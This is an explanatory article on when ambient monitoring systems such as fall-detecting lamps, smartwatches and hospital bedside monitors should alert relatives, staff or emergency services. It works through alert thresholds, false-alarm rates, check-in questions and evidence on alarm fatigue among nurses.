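# When ambient AI monitors should alert someone other than the user

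## What do ambient AI monitors watch for, and whom can they alert?

An ambient monitor observes a person continuously through sensors, devices or conversations. Some monitors only keep a log or speak to the person they observe. Others can escalate, which means alerting someone else to a concern, such as a relative, a nurse, an employer, an ambulance service or the police. The recipient is whoever gets the alert.

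About 80 care homes in Lancashire and South Cumbria, England, have Nobi lamps, which are ceiling lights with optical sensors, radar and a processor to detect falls. When a lamp detects a fall, it asks aloud whether the resident is okay, according to Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third*. If the resident calls for help or doesn't answer, the care team receives a message with an image of where and how the resident fell.

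The lamp's makers had other choices at that point. The lamp could log the fall for the morning without alerting anyone, speak only to the resident, alert one carer or everyone on shift, ring a son or daughter, or call an ambulance before any member of staff has looked. Alerting nobody is dangerous. *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria* (Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues) cites a UK review in which about 20% of older people who fell stayed down for more than an hour. But calling an ambulance for someone who sat down on the floor to find a slipper wastes the crew's time and may frighten the resident. Messages to staff brought help sooner. Staff took 11 minutes on average to respond when the lamps first ran in a learning mode, which registered falls without alerting anyone, and just under 3 minutes once the messages went out.

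### Monitors in use in 2026

Hospital monitors nearly always alert clinicians. Bedside monitors track heart rhythm and breathing, and software searches patient records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Newer systems monitor the room itself. Emory Healthcare (2025) fitted 32 rooms with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to warn staff up to 30 seconds before a patient falls. An automated voice also tells the patient to stay in bed. UCHealth, a Colorado group of 15 hospitals, is introducing hellocare, a camera platform that can alert nurses when a patient at risk of falling stands up (UCHealth, *New AI upgrades in hospital rooms will enhance patient care and communication*, 2026). Ardent, another American hospital group, is installing the same platform in more than 2,000 rooms (*Ardent Expands AI Virtual Nursing in 2,000 Hospital Rooms*).

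Motion and bed sensors in private homes usually alert relatives, because there is no nurse on site. The Canadian company CHAH Technology also alerts clinicians. Its system, described in *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?* (Congdon, 2026), uses optical sensors to track movement around the home and a mattress pad to measure sleep quality and body temperature. A fall or a stove left on triggers an alert to both the medical team and the family. The company is also testing a sensor that counts toilet flushes. Frequent flushing plus a slightly raised temperature suggests a urinary tract infection, and the company then sends a nurse within an hour to do a dipstick test. This account comes from the founder. Only a limited group of private users has the service so far, and researchers at McMaster University are still studying it.

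Cameras for families collect far more than motion sensors do but send it to much the same people. The Singapore company Hello Ello promises to alert caregivers within 60 seconds of a fall, a faint, wandering, smoke or signs of distress, according to a press release published by LiveNews.co.nz, *Hello Ello launches with AI care camera* (2026). Samsung's home platform can look for a fallen relative through a robot vacuum's camera, according to The Next Web's *Samsung turns its smart home into a remote care system* (2026). General-purpose cameras are gaining similar features. Subscribers get written descriptions of what their cameras recorded and a summary each evening, according to Google's *Gemini for Home*. Amazon's Ring has a feature that learns a property's routine and alerts the owner to departures from it. Some Ring cameras can also speak to the person in view while a live agent reviews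 the footage, according to eWeek's *Ring Rolls Out AI-Powered Security Tools and Hub-Free Sensors*.

Wearables are the consumer products most likely to contact emergency services directly. After a hard fall, Apple's watch taps the wrist and sounds an alarm. If the wearer then stays still for about a minute, the watch starts a 30-second countdown, then calls an emergency number and messages the wearer's emergency contacts. Google added a similar sequence for breathing emergencies in August 2026. Rudrapatna and Gadh (2026) say in *How your Pixel Watch steps in if you stop breathing* that the feature is available in several European countries and that the US Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated it. Medical-alert pendants usually alert a monitoring centre rather than calling an ambulance directly. For *6 Best Medical Alert Systems With Fall Detection in 2026*, AARP tested more than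 30 devices with staged falls and found that none detected falls perfectly.

Kadem and other engineers use "ambient" only for sensors that nobody wears. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 48 studies, compares these with wearable sensors. A watch gives precise readings of one person, who has to keep it on and charged. A radar or camera on the wall works without anyone's cooperation, but it covers everyone in the room.

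In workplaces, alerts generally go to the owner or a manager. Apps for Ring cameras alert shopkeepers to queues, smoke or suspected theft. Some monitors that hospitals buy to protect patients also observe staff. For example, hellocare can confirm whether a nurse washed their hands on entering the room.

A chat assistant receives only what the user types or says, from which its operator may infer a suicidal crisis or a planned attack. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a contact for the company to alert about suicide risk, and AI companies also report some users to the police. Experience with chat may not apply to sensors, because people choose to talk to a chatbot and decide what to leave out, whereas a motion sensor detects anyone who moves within its range. The chatbot's operator also often does not know where the user is and cannot check whether anyone is hurt.

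### Devices that companies have planned

Public information about OpenAI's home speaker comes mainly from press reports. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) described a device, due in early 2027, that learns about its users and their surroundings. By July, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, was reporting that it had a battery and parts that move on their own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*, adds that it may draw on a user's emails and become more proactive over time. The functions in that account are controlling appliances, playing media, responding to messages and answering questions, with no mention of alerting relatives or emergency services. The nearest existing product is probably ElliQ, a talking companion for older adults that can track heart rate and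 blood pressure, which Intuition Robotics released in 2022.

Smaller plans include more detail about escalation. Ring lists an upcoming app that would tell relatives when an older person misses their usual morning activity and whether the paid carer arrived on time. According to Lancaster University's *Functionalities of the Nobi device*, Nobi plans staff badges that would show how much care each resident gets and who gives it.

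### From signal to help

The process that leads from a sensor reading to a person who helps has up to seven steps, though few products include all of them. Google's loss-of-pulse feature is a good example because *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes nearly all the steps.

The watch measures blood flow at the wrist with a green light on its back. When the pulse signal drops suddenly while the arm is still, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the wearer has gone from having a pulse to having none, and additional light sensors check for a weak pulse that the green light missed. Any system of this kind needs an alert threshold, the estimated probability above which it sends an alert.

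The third step is to check with the monitored person. The watch vibrates and shows a message, then adds a sound, and the wearer can clear it with a tap or a deliberate arm movement. If the wearer doesn't respond within 35 seconds, the watch tries to call for help. In one validation study, the check-in appeared 16 times, and wearers cleared it 15 times. Without it, most of those 15 alerts would presumably have reached an emergency dispatcher. The check-in works well here because a person with no pulse cannot respond. It is a weaker filter for someone with dementia, who may not understand the question, or for someone planning suicide, who may say everything is fine.

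Human review means that a trained person checks the flagged case before the alert goes out. The watch's alerts go out without this step, which leaves the checking to the emergency dispatcher. UCHealth relies heavily on human review. Its *Creating space and time for the art of nursing* (2026) reports that heart-monitoring technicians reviewed and dealt with over 13 million alarms in the 2026 fiscal year, for an average of 850 patients a day. That is about 42 alarms per patient per day. Review does not remove every false alert. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente, another hospital group, estimates in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that about half the alerts from the central monitoring team there are false.

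A person or a rule has to choose who receives each alert. The choice is easy when someone's heart has stopped, because each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by 7–10%. A possible urinary infection can wait an hour for a nurse.

An alert's usefulness depends partly on the details it includes. Google's watch reports to the dispatcher a suspected loss of pulse, that the wearer is not responding, where they are, and that a wearable made the call. In contrast, the BioButton, a chest sensor for heart rate, temperature and breathing, gave nurses less to act on at UC Davis Health, a hospital system that piloted it for about a year and then dropped it. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that its notifications flagged changes in vital signs without specifics, so she often followed them up and found nothing.

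The last step is the response, which can still fail. Google warns that emergency services may not respond, and a watch with no signal cannot call them. Nobi's app alerts everyone who has logged in for the shift. When staff close a fall alert, they can also pause fall detection in that room, for 15 minutes by default, and a second fall during the pause would not trigger an alert.

### How to count right and wrong alerts

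*Accuracy and Usability of a Novel Algorithm for Detection of Irregular Pulse* reports a 2019 test that compared a smartwatch with an electrocardiogram (ECG), the standard heart recording. The watch checked 30-second stretches of pulse data for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

| | ECG: atrial fibrillation | ECG: no atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|
| **Watch flagged it** | 54 true alerts | 5 false alerts |
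| **Watch stayed silent** | 1 missed case | 254 correct silences |

A false alert reports an event that did not occur, and a missed case is a real problem that brought no alert. The watch's sensitivity, the share of real problems it detected, was 98.2% (54 of 55). Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that were real, was 91.5% (54 of 59). Both figures cover only the 314 stretches of data, out of 2,538 from the 40 wearers, that were clean enough for the watch to classify.

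The base rate is how often the problem occurs among the people or hours that the system monitors. In this test it was very high, 55 in 314. Suppose the same watch, with the same error rates, checked 100,000 stretches of which only 100 showed atrial fibrillation. It would catch 98 of them but also flag about 1,930 healthy stretches, so the positive predictive value would fall from 91.5% to about 5%.

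Emergencies are much rarer than that. Shah and Sunshine report one errant call in just over 21 person-years of wear, and say that collecting hundreds of real cases would take millions of person-years. If a real loss of pulse happens about once in 10,000 years of wear, then 10,000 people wearing the watch for a year would have one real emergency and around 480 errant calls. Both rates are rough, and the errant-call rate is based on a single call, but most calls would be false even if either rate were off by a factor of ten.

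A buyer can therefore learn little from a claim of accuracy alone. Capstick and colleagues repeat a figure of "100% accuracy and zero missed falls" from earlier Nobi pilots. Zero missed falls describes only sensitivity, and a lamp that sent an alert every minute could achieve it. The same region had tried cheaper radar sensors in 2023, and care homes complained of false alerts and alarm fatigue, meaning slower or absent responses after many needless alarms.

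Alerts that predict an event are harder to score than alerts that detect a fall. In a hospital trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, software flagged 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions as high-risk. Of the flagged patients whom clinicians did not reassess or treat within a day, 2.07% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 1.06% of those whom clinicians did reassess or treat. The positive predictive value looks very low, but some of the alerts that look false may have prevented the cardiac arrest they predicted. The trial was not randomized, however, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Whether an alert was actionable, meaning that it led someone to act or should have, is a separate question from whether it was accurate. At UC Davis, for example, Beebe says nurses were already spotting the sickest patients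 faster than the BioButton did.

### Buyer, user and monitored person

In elder care, the person who pays for a monitor, the person who chooses its settings and the person it monitors are frequently different people, whereas one person often fills all three roles with a watch. KFF Health News' *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera*, a report from the early 2020s, describes how Deb Weathers-Jablonski bought and installed nine motion sensors because her mother, who had Alzheimer's disease, had walked out barefoot on a rainy night. The alerts went to the daughter's phone. In the Lancashire homes, the regional health board paid for the lamps that monitor residents, and staff answer the alerts. Hello Ello says its core users are "not necessarily the elderly themselves".

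Sometimes the monitored person helps decide how they are monitored. Charles Vergos, 92, did not want cameras in his house but agreed to his niece's sensors once he knew they took no pictures. Residents monitored by Nobi can choose a full image, a stick figure or no image. Consent is harder with dementia. One family liked the CHAH system but held back because the mother could not actively agree to it.

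Buyers may also misread the sensor data. One woman in the KFF report took it as proof that her father was active around the house, until she realised that the system was logging his dog. Some older people change their behaviour to avoid false alerts, and their relatives don't see this on their phones. Clara Berridge, who studies elder-care technology at the University of Washington, interviewed a woman who had stopped falling asleep in her recliner because her stillness would trigger an alert to her family. Another older person reported rushing in the bathroom for fear of setting off an alert.

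## How likely must an emergency be before an alert is worth sending?

False alerts waste carers' time and can unsettle the monitored person, but failing to send an alert after a real fall usually does much more harm. Whoever sets the alert threshold has to weigh these two mistakes against each other, and can do so with a simple formula from medicine.

Let B be the benefit of alerting someone to a real emergency rather than staying silent, and let C be the cost of a false alert. If the emergency is real with probability p, sending the alert gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)C. It is worth sending when the gain exceeds the loss:

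pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If C is 1 and B is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Anyone who accepts that ratio also accepts 19 false alerts for each real one among the alerts that barely meet the threshold.

Pauker and Kassirer devised the rule for doctors who must decide on a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the original, equivalent form as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy person. Doctors often apply the rule by instinct. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

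An alert helps only if someone acts on it. If the recipient acts with probability r, the average gain shrinks to prB and the threshold rises to C/(rB + C). With r at 0.5, the 5% threshold becomes 1/10.5, or about 9.5%. This formula includes the full harm C of a false alert even when the recipient ignores it, which is right for a message that wakes someone up or reveals something private. Some false alerts do harm only if someone responds, as when an ambulance makes an unnecessary trip. In that case C is also multiplied by r, and the threshold returns to 5%.

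The threshold for sending an alert also depends on how effective the help is. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally bad side effect. It makes sense only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Similarly, a good night-time response team can justify alerts that would be pointless if nobody were free to come.

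### Why each recipient needs a separate threshold

B, C and r depend on who gets the alert. Suppose a sensor picks up signs that an older woman has fallen in her flat. The numbers below are invented, on a scale where a needless message to the neighbour does 1 unit of harm.

| Recipient | B | C | r | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour with a key | 19 | 1 | 0.5 | 9.5% |
| Daughter two hours away | 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 16% |
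| Ambulance service | 19 | 6 | 0.95 | 25% |
| Housing manager | 10 | 20 | 0.9 | 69% |

The daughter nearly always answers, but she can do little from two hours away. An ambulance crew can do a lot, but a wasted trip may delay help for someone else. The housing manager might take a false alert as a sign that the woman can no longer live alone, so it could do her serious harm. At an estimated probability of 20%, the system should message the neighbour and the daughter but not the ambulance service or the housing manager.

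These thresholds also change as events unfold. Once the neighbour replies that he is on his way, calling an ambulance adds less, so the threshold for calling one rises. If he goes in and finds her on the floor, p is close to 100% and an ambulance should come.

### What happens when emergencies are rare

In another invented example, a company monitors 1,000 homes, where an average of one person a day has a serious fall. The system detects 95% of these falls and also sends 20 false alerts a day. That makes 0.95 real alerts out of 20.95, so only about 4.5% of alerts are real.

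Suppose the system first asks "Are you all right?" and alerts someone only if the person asks for help or doesn't answer. If the question cancels 90% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones, 2 false alerts and about 0.9 real ones remain each day, and the share of alerts that are real rises to about 31%.

| | Alerts at once | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts per day | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| False alerts per day | 20 | 2 |
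| Share of alerts that are real | 4.5% | 31% |
| Missed falls per year | 18 | 36 |

The question doubles the number of missed falls, from about 18 a year to about 36. In return it prevents some 6,600 false alerts.

Twenty false alerts a day from 1,000 homes is one per home every 50 days, which is optimistic compared with published tests of wearable detectors. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a trial with nine care-home residents in which the detector caught the only fall but gave 10 false alarms in 214 hours, or about one per resident per day. A detector can give frequent false alarms even if it has high specificity, the share of non-emergencies for which it sends no alert. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, a specificity of 95.5% meant more than five false alarms an hour, because the detector checks for a fall so many times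 in that period. The most promising method in that study detected over 80% of falls but still gave a false alarm every two hours.

### Asking the person first

A monitor can ask the user instead of staying silent or sending an alert, and this third option changes the thresholds. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* analyzes the choice for LookOut, a Microsoft program from the 1990s that guessed from an email whether its reader wanted to schedule a meeting. The program could do nothing, ask the reader, or open the calendar. Asking is less annoying than acting when the guess is wrong, but less useful when it is right. The program therefore needs two thresholds, a lower one for asking and a higher one for acting.

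The same calculation works for the fall monitor, again with B as 19 and C as 1. Suppose that a needless question does 0.02 of harm. Asking first keeps 95% of the benefit when the fall is real. When it isn't, the expected harm drops from 1 to 0.12, with 0.1 from the tenth of false alerts that still get through and 0.02 from the question. The system should then stay silent below a probability of about 0.7%, ask between 0.7% and 48%, and alert someone at once above 48%. Above that point, the benefit lost by asking first in real falls outweighs the harm avoided by preventing false alerts.

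Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026), a team of engineers and cardiologists in the Netherlands, measured how quickly people can cancel a smartwatch alarm for cardiac arrest. In *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, 26 people wore smartwatches that sounded or vibrated at random times during one day, and were asked to cancel each alarm as fast as they could. Half of the responses came within three seconds. Wearers would cancel an estimated 98.3% of vibrating alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20, and somewhat fewer of the alarms that only beeped.

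Two cardiac-arrest detectors that other teams are developing would each raise more than 500 false alarms per wearer per year. Hup and colleagues estimate that waiting 10 seconds before alerting would cut that to about nine, and waiting 20 seconds to about two, though they suspect even two is too many. Each 10 seconds of waiting would also reduce the wearer's chance of survival by about 1%, so they argue that Google should shorten its 35-second check.

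That advice may be premature. The volunteers were awake, expected the alarms and could win money for responding quickly, and none was older than 64. Wearers in Google's own tests responded more slowly, cancelling 90% of 31 false alarms within 15 seconds and 97% within 35. The longer wait seems to be working. Jake Sunshine, a scientist behind Google's feature, has said that its false-positive rate since launch is lower than in the earlier research, according to UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026), an Italian university's account of his talk that gives no figure.

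A good check-in can also let the detector catch more emergencies. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* reports that Google's watch detected only 67% of simulated losses of pulse in a test. Hup and colleagues suggest making such detectors more sensitive and letting wearers cancel the extra false alarms. But if a detector is too sensitive, the wearer will be canceling alarms all day. In the developers' own tests on *SisFall*, a collection of recorded falls and everyday movements, the worst versions of a detector set to miss virtually no falls mistook up to seven in ten everyday activities for falls.

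Some people can't answer a monitor at all, so silence has to count as a reason to send the alert. A pendant, by contrast, does nothing unless the wearer presses it. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90 in Cambridge, England, for a year. They recorded 143 falls in which the person was alone and could not get up, and in at least 40 of these the person spent an hour or more on the floor. Call alarms were widely available but went unused in most of the falls with a long wait. Some people thought the alarms were not meant for them or worried about losing independence, and others had practical difficulties. People with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of a long wait, after adjustment for age, sex and mobility.

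A wrong "I'm fine" is harder to handle. In the 1,000 homes, about 18 people a day truthfully say they are all right, and one person every three weeks says so after a serious fall. Only about 1 in 380 of these answers is wrong, far below the 5% threshold, so the system should not send an alert. If half of the people in real trouble said they were fine, as might happen with dementia or a suicidal crisis, about 2.6% of the answers would be wrong, which is still below 5%. But if a real alert did 100 times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold would be about 1%, and the system should alert someone despite the answer. The system should treat a reassuring reply as evidence that lowers p, by an amount that depends on who gives it.

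### Comparing systems by net benefit

Net benefit is a way to score a whole alert system instead of a single alert. It is the basis of decision curve analysis, which medical researchers use to compare diagnostic tests. The score is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, after multiplying the false positives by the odds at the threshold:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)

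Here t is the threshold. Researchers usually divide the result by the number of patients. Vickers and colleagues compare the result to a wine importer's profit. Real cases are income, false positives are spending in a foreign currency, and the odds are the exchange rate. A doctor who orders a prostate biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive cancer is above 10% treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy, so nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

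At a 5% threshold, the exchange rate is 1/19. The monitor that alerts at once scores 0.95 − 20/19, or about −0.1 falls a day, which is slightly worse than having no monitor. The version that asks first scores 0.90 − 2/19, or about 0.8, which is as good as catching 0.8 falls a day with no false alerts. A monitor does more harm than good by its buyers' own standard if the share of its alerts that are real is below the threshold they would accept.

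### Thresholds that staff can keep up with

The net benefit formula has no term for how many alerts the staff can handle. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) add one in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*. In their example, a model picks patients for intensive care when only three beds are free, so a fourth patient has no bed even if the model was right to flag them. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then does more harm. A home-care company with one night responder has a similar problem when two people fall at once.

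Another method sets the threshold according to how many alarms staff can handle. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, using the records of 48,790 admissions to a 708-bed South Korean hospital. Their software gives each ward patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. They counted the alarms each cutoff would have produced and kept the cutoffs from 23 to 39, which gave 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days, a range that earlier studies had found manageable. From these they chose 29, which had the highest sensitivity of the cutoffs with specificity above 95%.

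They compared this with statistical methods that don't account for workload. Maximizing Youden's index gives the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The F1 score balances sensitivity against positive predictive value.

| Method | Cutoff | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 15 | 78% | 1.2% | 19.2 | 255 minutes |
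| Workload cap | 29 | 59% | 2.9% | 6.4 | 219 minutes |
| F1 score | 60 | 19% | 13.6% | 0.7 | 147 minutes |

The workload cap produces a third as many alarms as the lower cutoff set by Youden's index, but it gives about half an hour less warning and misses a quarter of the events the lower cutoff would have caught. These results come from past records at one hospital, with at most one alarm counted per patient per day. Jang and colleagues did not test whether patients fared better. Several of them work for AITRICS, and the team was evaluating software it had developed.

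By their figures, lowering the cutoff from 29 to 15 would add roughly 230 false readings for each extra correct one. That may well not be worthwhile, but it depends on B and C, which the workload method leaves out. A cap makes sense when extra alarms would go unanswered, and hospitals have found that r tends to fall as alarms increase. It makes less sense when hiring another nurse would cost less than missing those cases. A cap should also apply to the average day, not to every day, because a company that stops at ten alerts on an icy morning would leave an eleventh person who fell without help.

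### Reliable probabilities and the cost of waiting

None of this works unless the estimated probabilities are right. A system is calibrated if about 10% of the cases it rates at 10% turn out to be real. A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's predictions by ten would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and skip the biopsy. Correcting such errors can make a model much more useful. In *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma*, a study of brain tumour scans, recalibration raised a model's net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264 at the same threshold.

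Monitors can lose their calibration in a new setting. Suppose a company calibrates a fall detector in care homes, then sells it to fitter people, who fall a tenth as often. A signal that meant a 30% chance of a fall in the care home now means about 4%. With a 5% threshold, the alert should no longer go out, but the software will still send it unless someone corrects the estimate.

Collecting more evidence improves the estimate but takes time. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) compared two cutoffs for a score that predicts death or a move to intensive care, using nearly 1.8 million admissions to American hospitals. At the lower cutoff, 9.0% of the warnings were right and the median warning came 16 hours ahead. At the higher cutoff, 14.2% were right, but the median warning came only 5 hours ahead and sensitivity fell from 52%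 to 39%.

Whether to wait for a further check depends on how quickly the benefit of an alert shrinks. Suppose p is 10% and the check would remove 90% of false alerts without losing any real ones. If B is 19 times C, as it might be for someone who is slowly losing weight or walking less, the check is worth doing unless the delay removes more than 43% of the benefit. Waiting a few days for more readings would probably remove far less than that.

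Suppose B is 1,000 times C, as it might be for a cardiac arrest. The check is then worth making only if the delay loses less than 0.8% of the benefit. Shah and Sunshine report that survival falls by up to 10% a minute. At that rate, the check can take about five seconds, or nearly a minute if p is only 1%. So a watch should call straight away when its signal is very strong, but it has time to ask its wearer first when the signal is weak.

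### When people can't agree on the costs

Any values for B and C are to some extent made up, because a death, a daughter's lost trust and a wasted ambulance trip have no common unit. But a company that refuses to choose a ratio still has to choose a threshold, and, as Horvitz noted, a threshold set by hand implies a judgement about the outcomes. A 50% threshold, for instance, means that helping in a real emergency is worth no more than avoiding one false alert, which few families would agree to if asked directly.

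People may also agree on a range when they can't agree on a number. Suppose a care company, its staff and the residents' families agree only that the benefit of a real alert is between 10 and 200 times the harm of a false one. The table shows the daily gain across the 1,000 homes compared with having no monitor, in units of the harm from one false alert. It leaves out the small bother of the question.

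| Value of a real alert | Threshold | Alerts at once | Asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | −10.5 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 27.5 | 43 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 170 | 178.5 |

Asking first is the better design at all three values and would remain so up to a ratio of about 380, so the company can choose it without settling the argument. For individual alerts, everyone agrees that a 15% chance of an emergency justifies an alert and a 0.2% chance does not. They disagree only between 0.5% and 9.1%, where the monitored person's own wishes could decide. Djulbegovic and colleagues do this in medicine by letting each patient weigh the harms of treatment differently. Someone who minds those harms twice as much as average has a treatment threshold twice as high.

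The formula handles some harms badly at any ratio. It treats every false alert as equally harmful, but the tenth in a month may make someone unplug the sensor. It also adds up gains and losses across different people, so a large saving for an employer could outweigh a serious harm to one worker. In such cases a flat rule may be better, for example never sending health alerts to an employer without the worker's consent, however high the probability of an emergency.

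## What have hospitals learned from alarms sent to clinicians?

The threshold formula treats the chance that a recipient acts on an alert as a fixed number. In hospitals, that chance seems to fall as alarms accumulate. Most of the evidence on alarm fatigue comes from wards and intensive care, because bedside monitors have sounded alarms there for decades, nurses answer them as part of their job, and researchers have filmed them doing it.

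Alarm fatigue came to public attention through patient deaths. In 2010 the American press reported on a patient whose monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a US government primer on patient safety, cites a 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation that found more than 200 deaths over five years in which staff had failed to heed monitor alarms.

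### Why so many alarms are false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at a San Francisco hospital in March 2013. They counted more than 2.5 million for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or about one every eight minutes for each bed. Four nurse researchers then compared all 12,671 alarms that warned of six serious heart-rhythm problems with the patients' other signals, such as blood pressure, and judged 88.8% of these alarms false.

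About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for an abnormally slow rhythm from the heart's lower chambers. Movement causes some of these errors. For example, brushing one's teeth can produce a heart trace that looks like a lethal rhythm.

One patient accounted for 5,725 of the checked alarms, or 45%. The patient's heartbeat signal was weak in six of the seven ECG leads, and the software kept missing beats. The seventh lead had a usable signal, so software that used all seven could have avoided the problem. Even if all 5,725 alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false, so this patient alone does not explain the overall result.

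Another patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have prevented most of them by raising the limit to 150 and changing the repeated rhythm alarm to a silent message, but nobody made these changes.

Even accurate alarms often needed no action. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device was already correcting the problem. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding an alarm would have avoided the other 156 alarms but delayed help by half a minute in those 12 episodes.

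Most alarms are brief in newborn care as well. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) followed 49 premature babies in a Nairobi hospital and counted 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Half of the oxygen readings fell outside the alarm limits, nearly always because they were above 96%. That upper limit is meant to prevent staff from giving too much oxygen, so it does little for a baby breathing ordinary air. Under the study's protocol, staff were supposed to switch it off for those babies, but they did not always do so.

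### Do nurses respond more slowly after many alarms?

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, placed up to six cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was accurate and led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 12.9% of alarms were actionable, compared with 1.0% on the general ward. Inaccurate readings were only part of the reason, since 95% of heart-rate alarms in intensive care were accurate but only 1% were actionable.

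The team then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window, and compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child's monitor in the previous two hours. They then fitted a statistical model to their recordings to estimate response times.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, time until nurses had answered 75% of alarms |
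|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

The median response time on the ward barely changed with the number of earlier alarms. It was 9.8 minutes after few alarms and 8.3 minutes after 80 or more. The slowest responses did differ, and after 80 or more alarms, a quarter of new ones went unanswered for nearly an hour.

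These figures come from 647 alarms, only 85 of them in the busiest category. The team could not adjust for how ill each child was or how much other work the nurse had, and either might increase alarms and also slow the response. They sought out nurses whose patients had high alarm rates, and they filmed only during the day on weekdays. Bonafide and colleagues describe the result as an association consistent with alarm fatigue and ask for larger studies.

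A slow response can also be reasonable. A nurse who has just found a loose sensor on a child may have good reason to finish with another patient before going back. A larger study at the same hospital, published in 2017, supports this explanation. In 551 hours of video covering 38 nurses and 100 children, only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* gives the average response time as seven minutes, while PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) gives it as more than ten. But the hospital also reports that nurses responded to the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and it concludes that they were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. That average is based on at most 50 alarms, so it is rough and could hide one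 or two dangerous delays.

Nurses in that study responded faster when they had only one patient and when the child had no relatives at the bedside. Perhaps they trusted a parent in the room to call for help. They also slowed down a little with each hour of the shift.

Emergency staff in Sweden prioritised alarms by urgency too. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132 seconds, though confirming an alarm is not the same as examining the patient. More frequent alarms barely slowed the response to high-severity ones. It took an extra 128 alarms an hour to add one second, whereas about five extra an hour added a second for low-severity alarms.

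Laboratory experiments avoid some of these complications because the experimenter decides how often the alarm is right. In 1995, Getty and colleagues found that people reacted more slowly to warnings when a smaller share of them were real. That same year, Bliss and colleagues found that most people matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If a quarter of alarms were real, they answered about a quarter of them.

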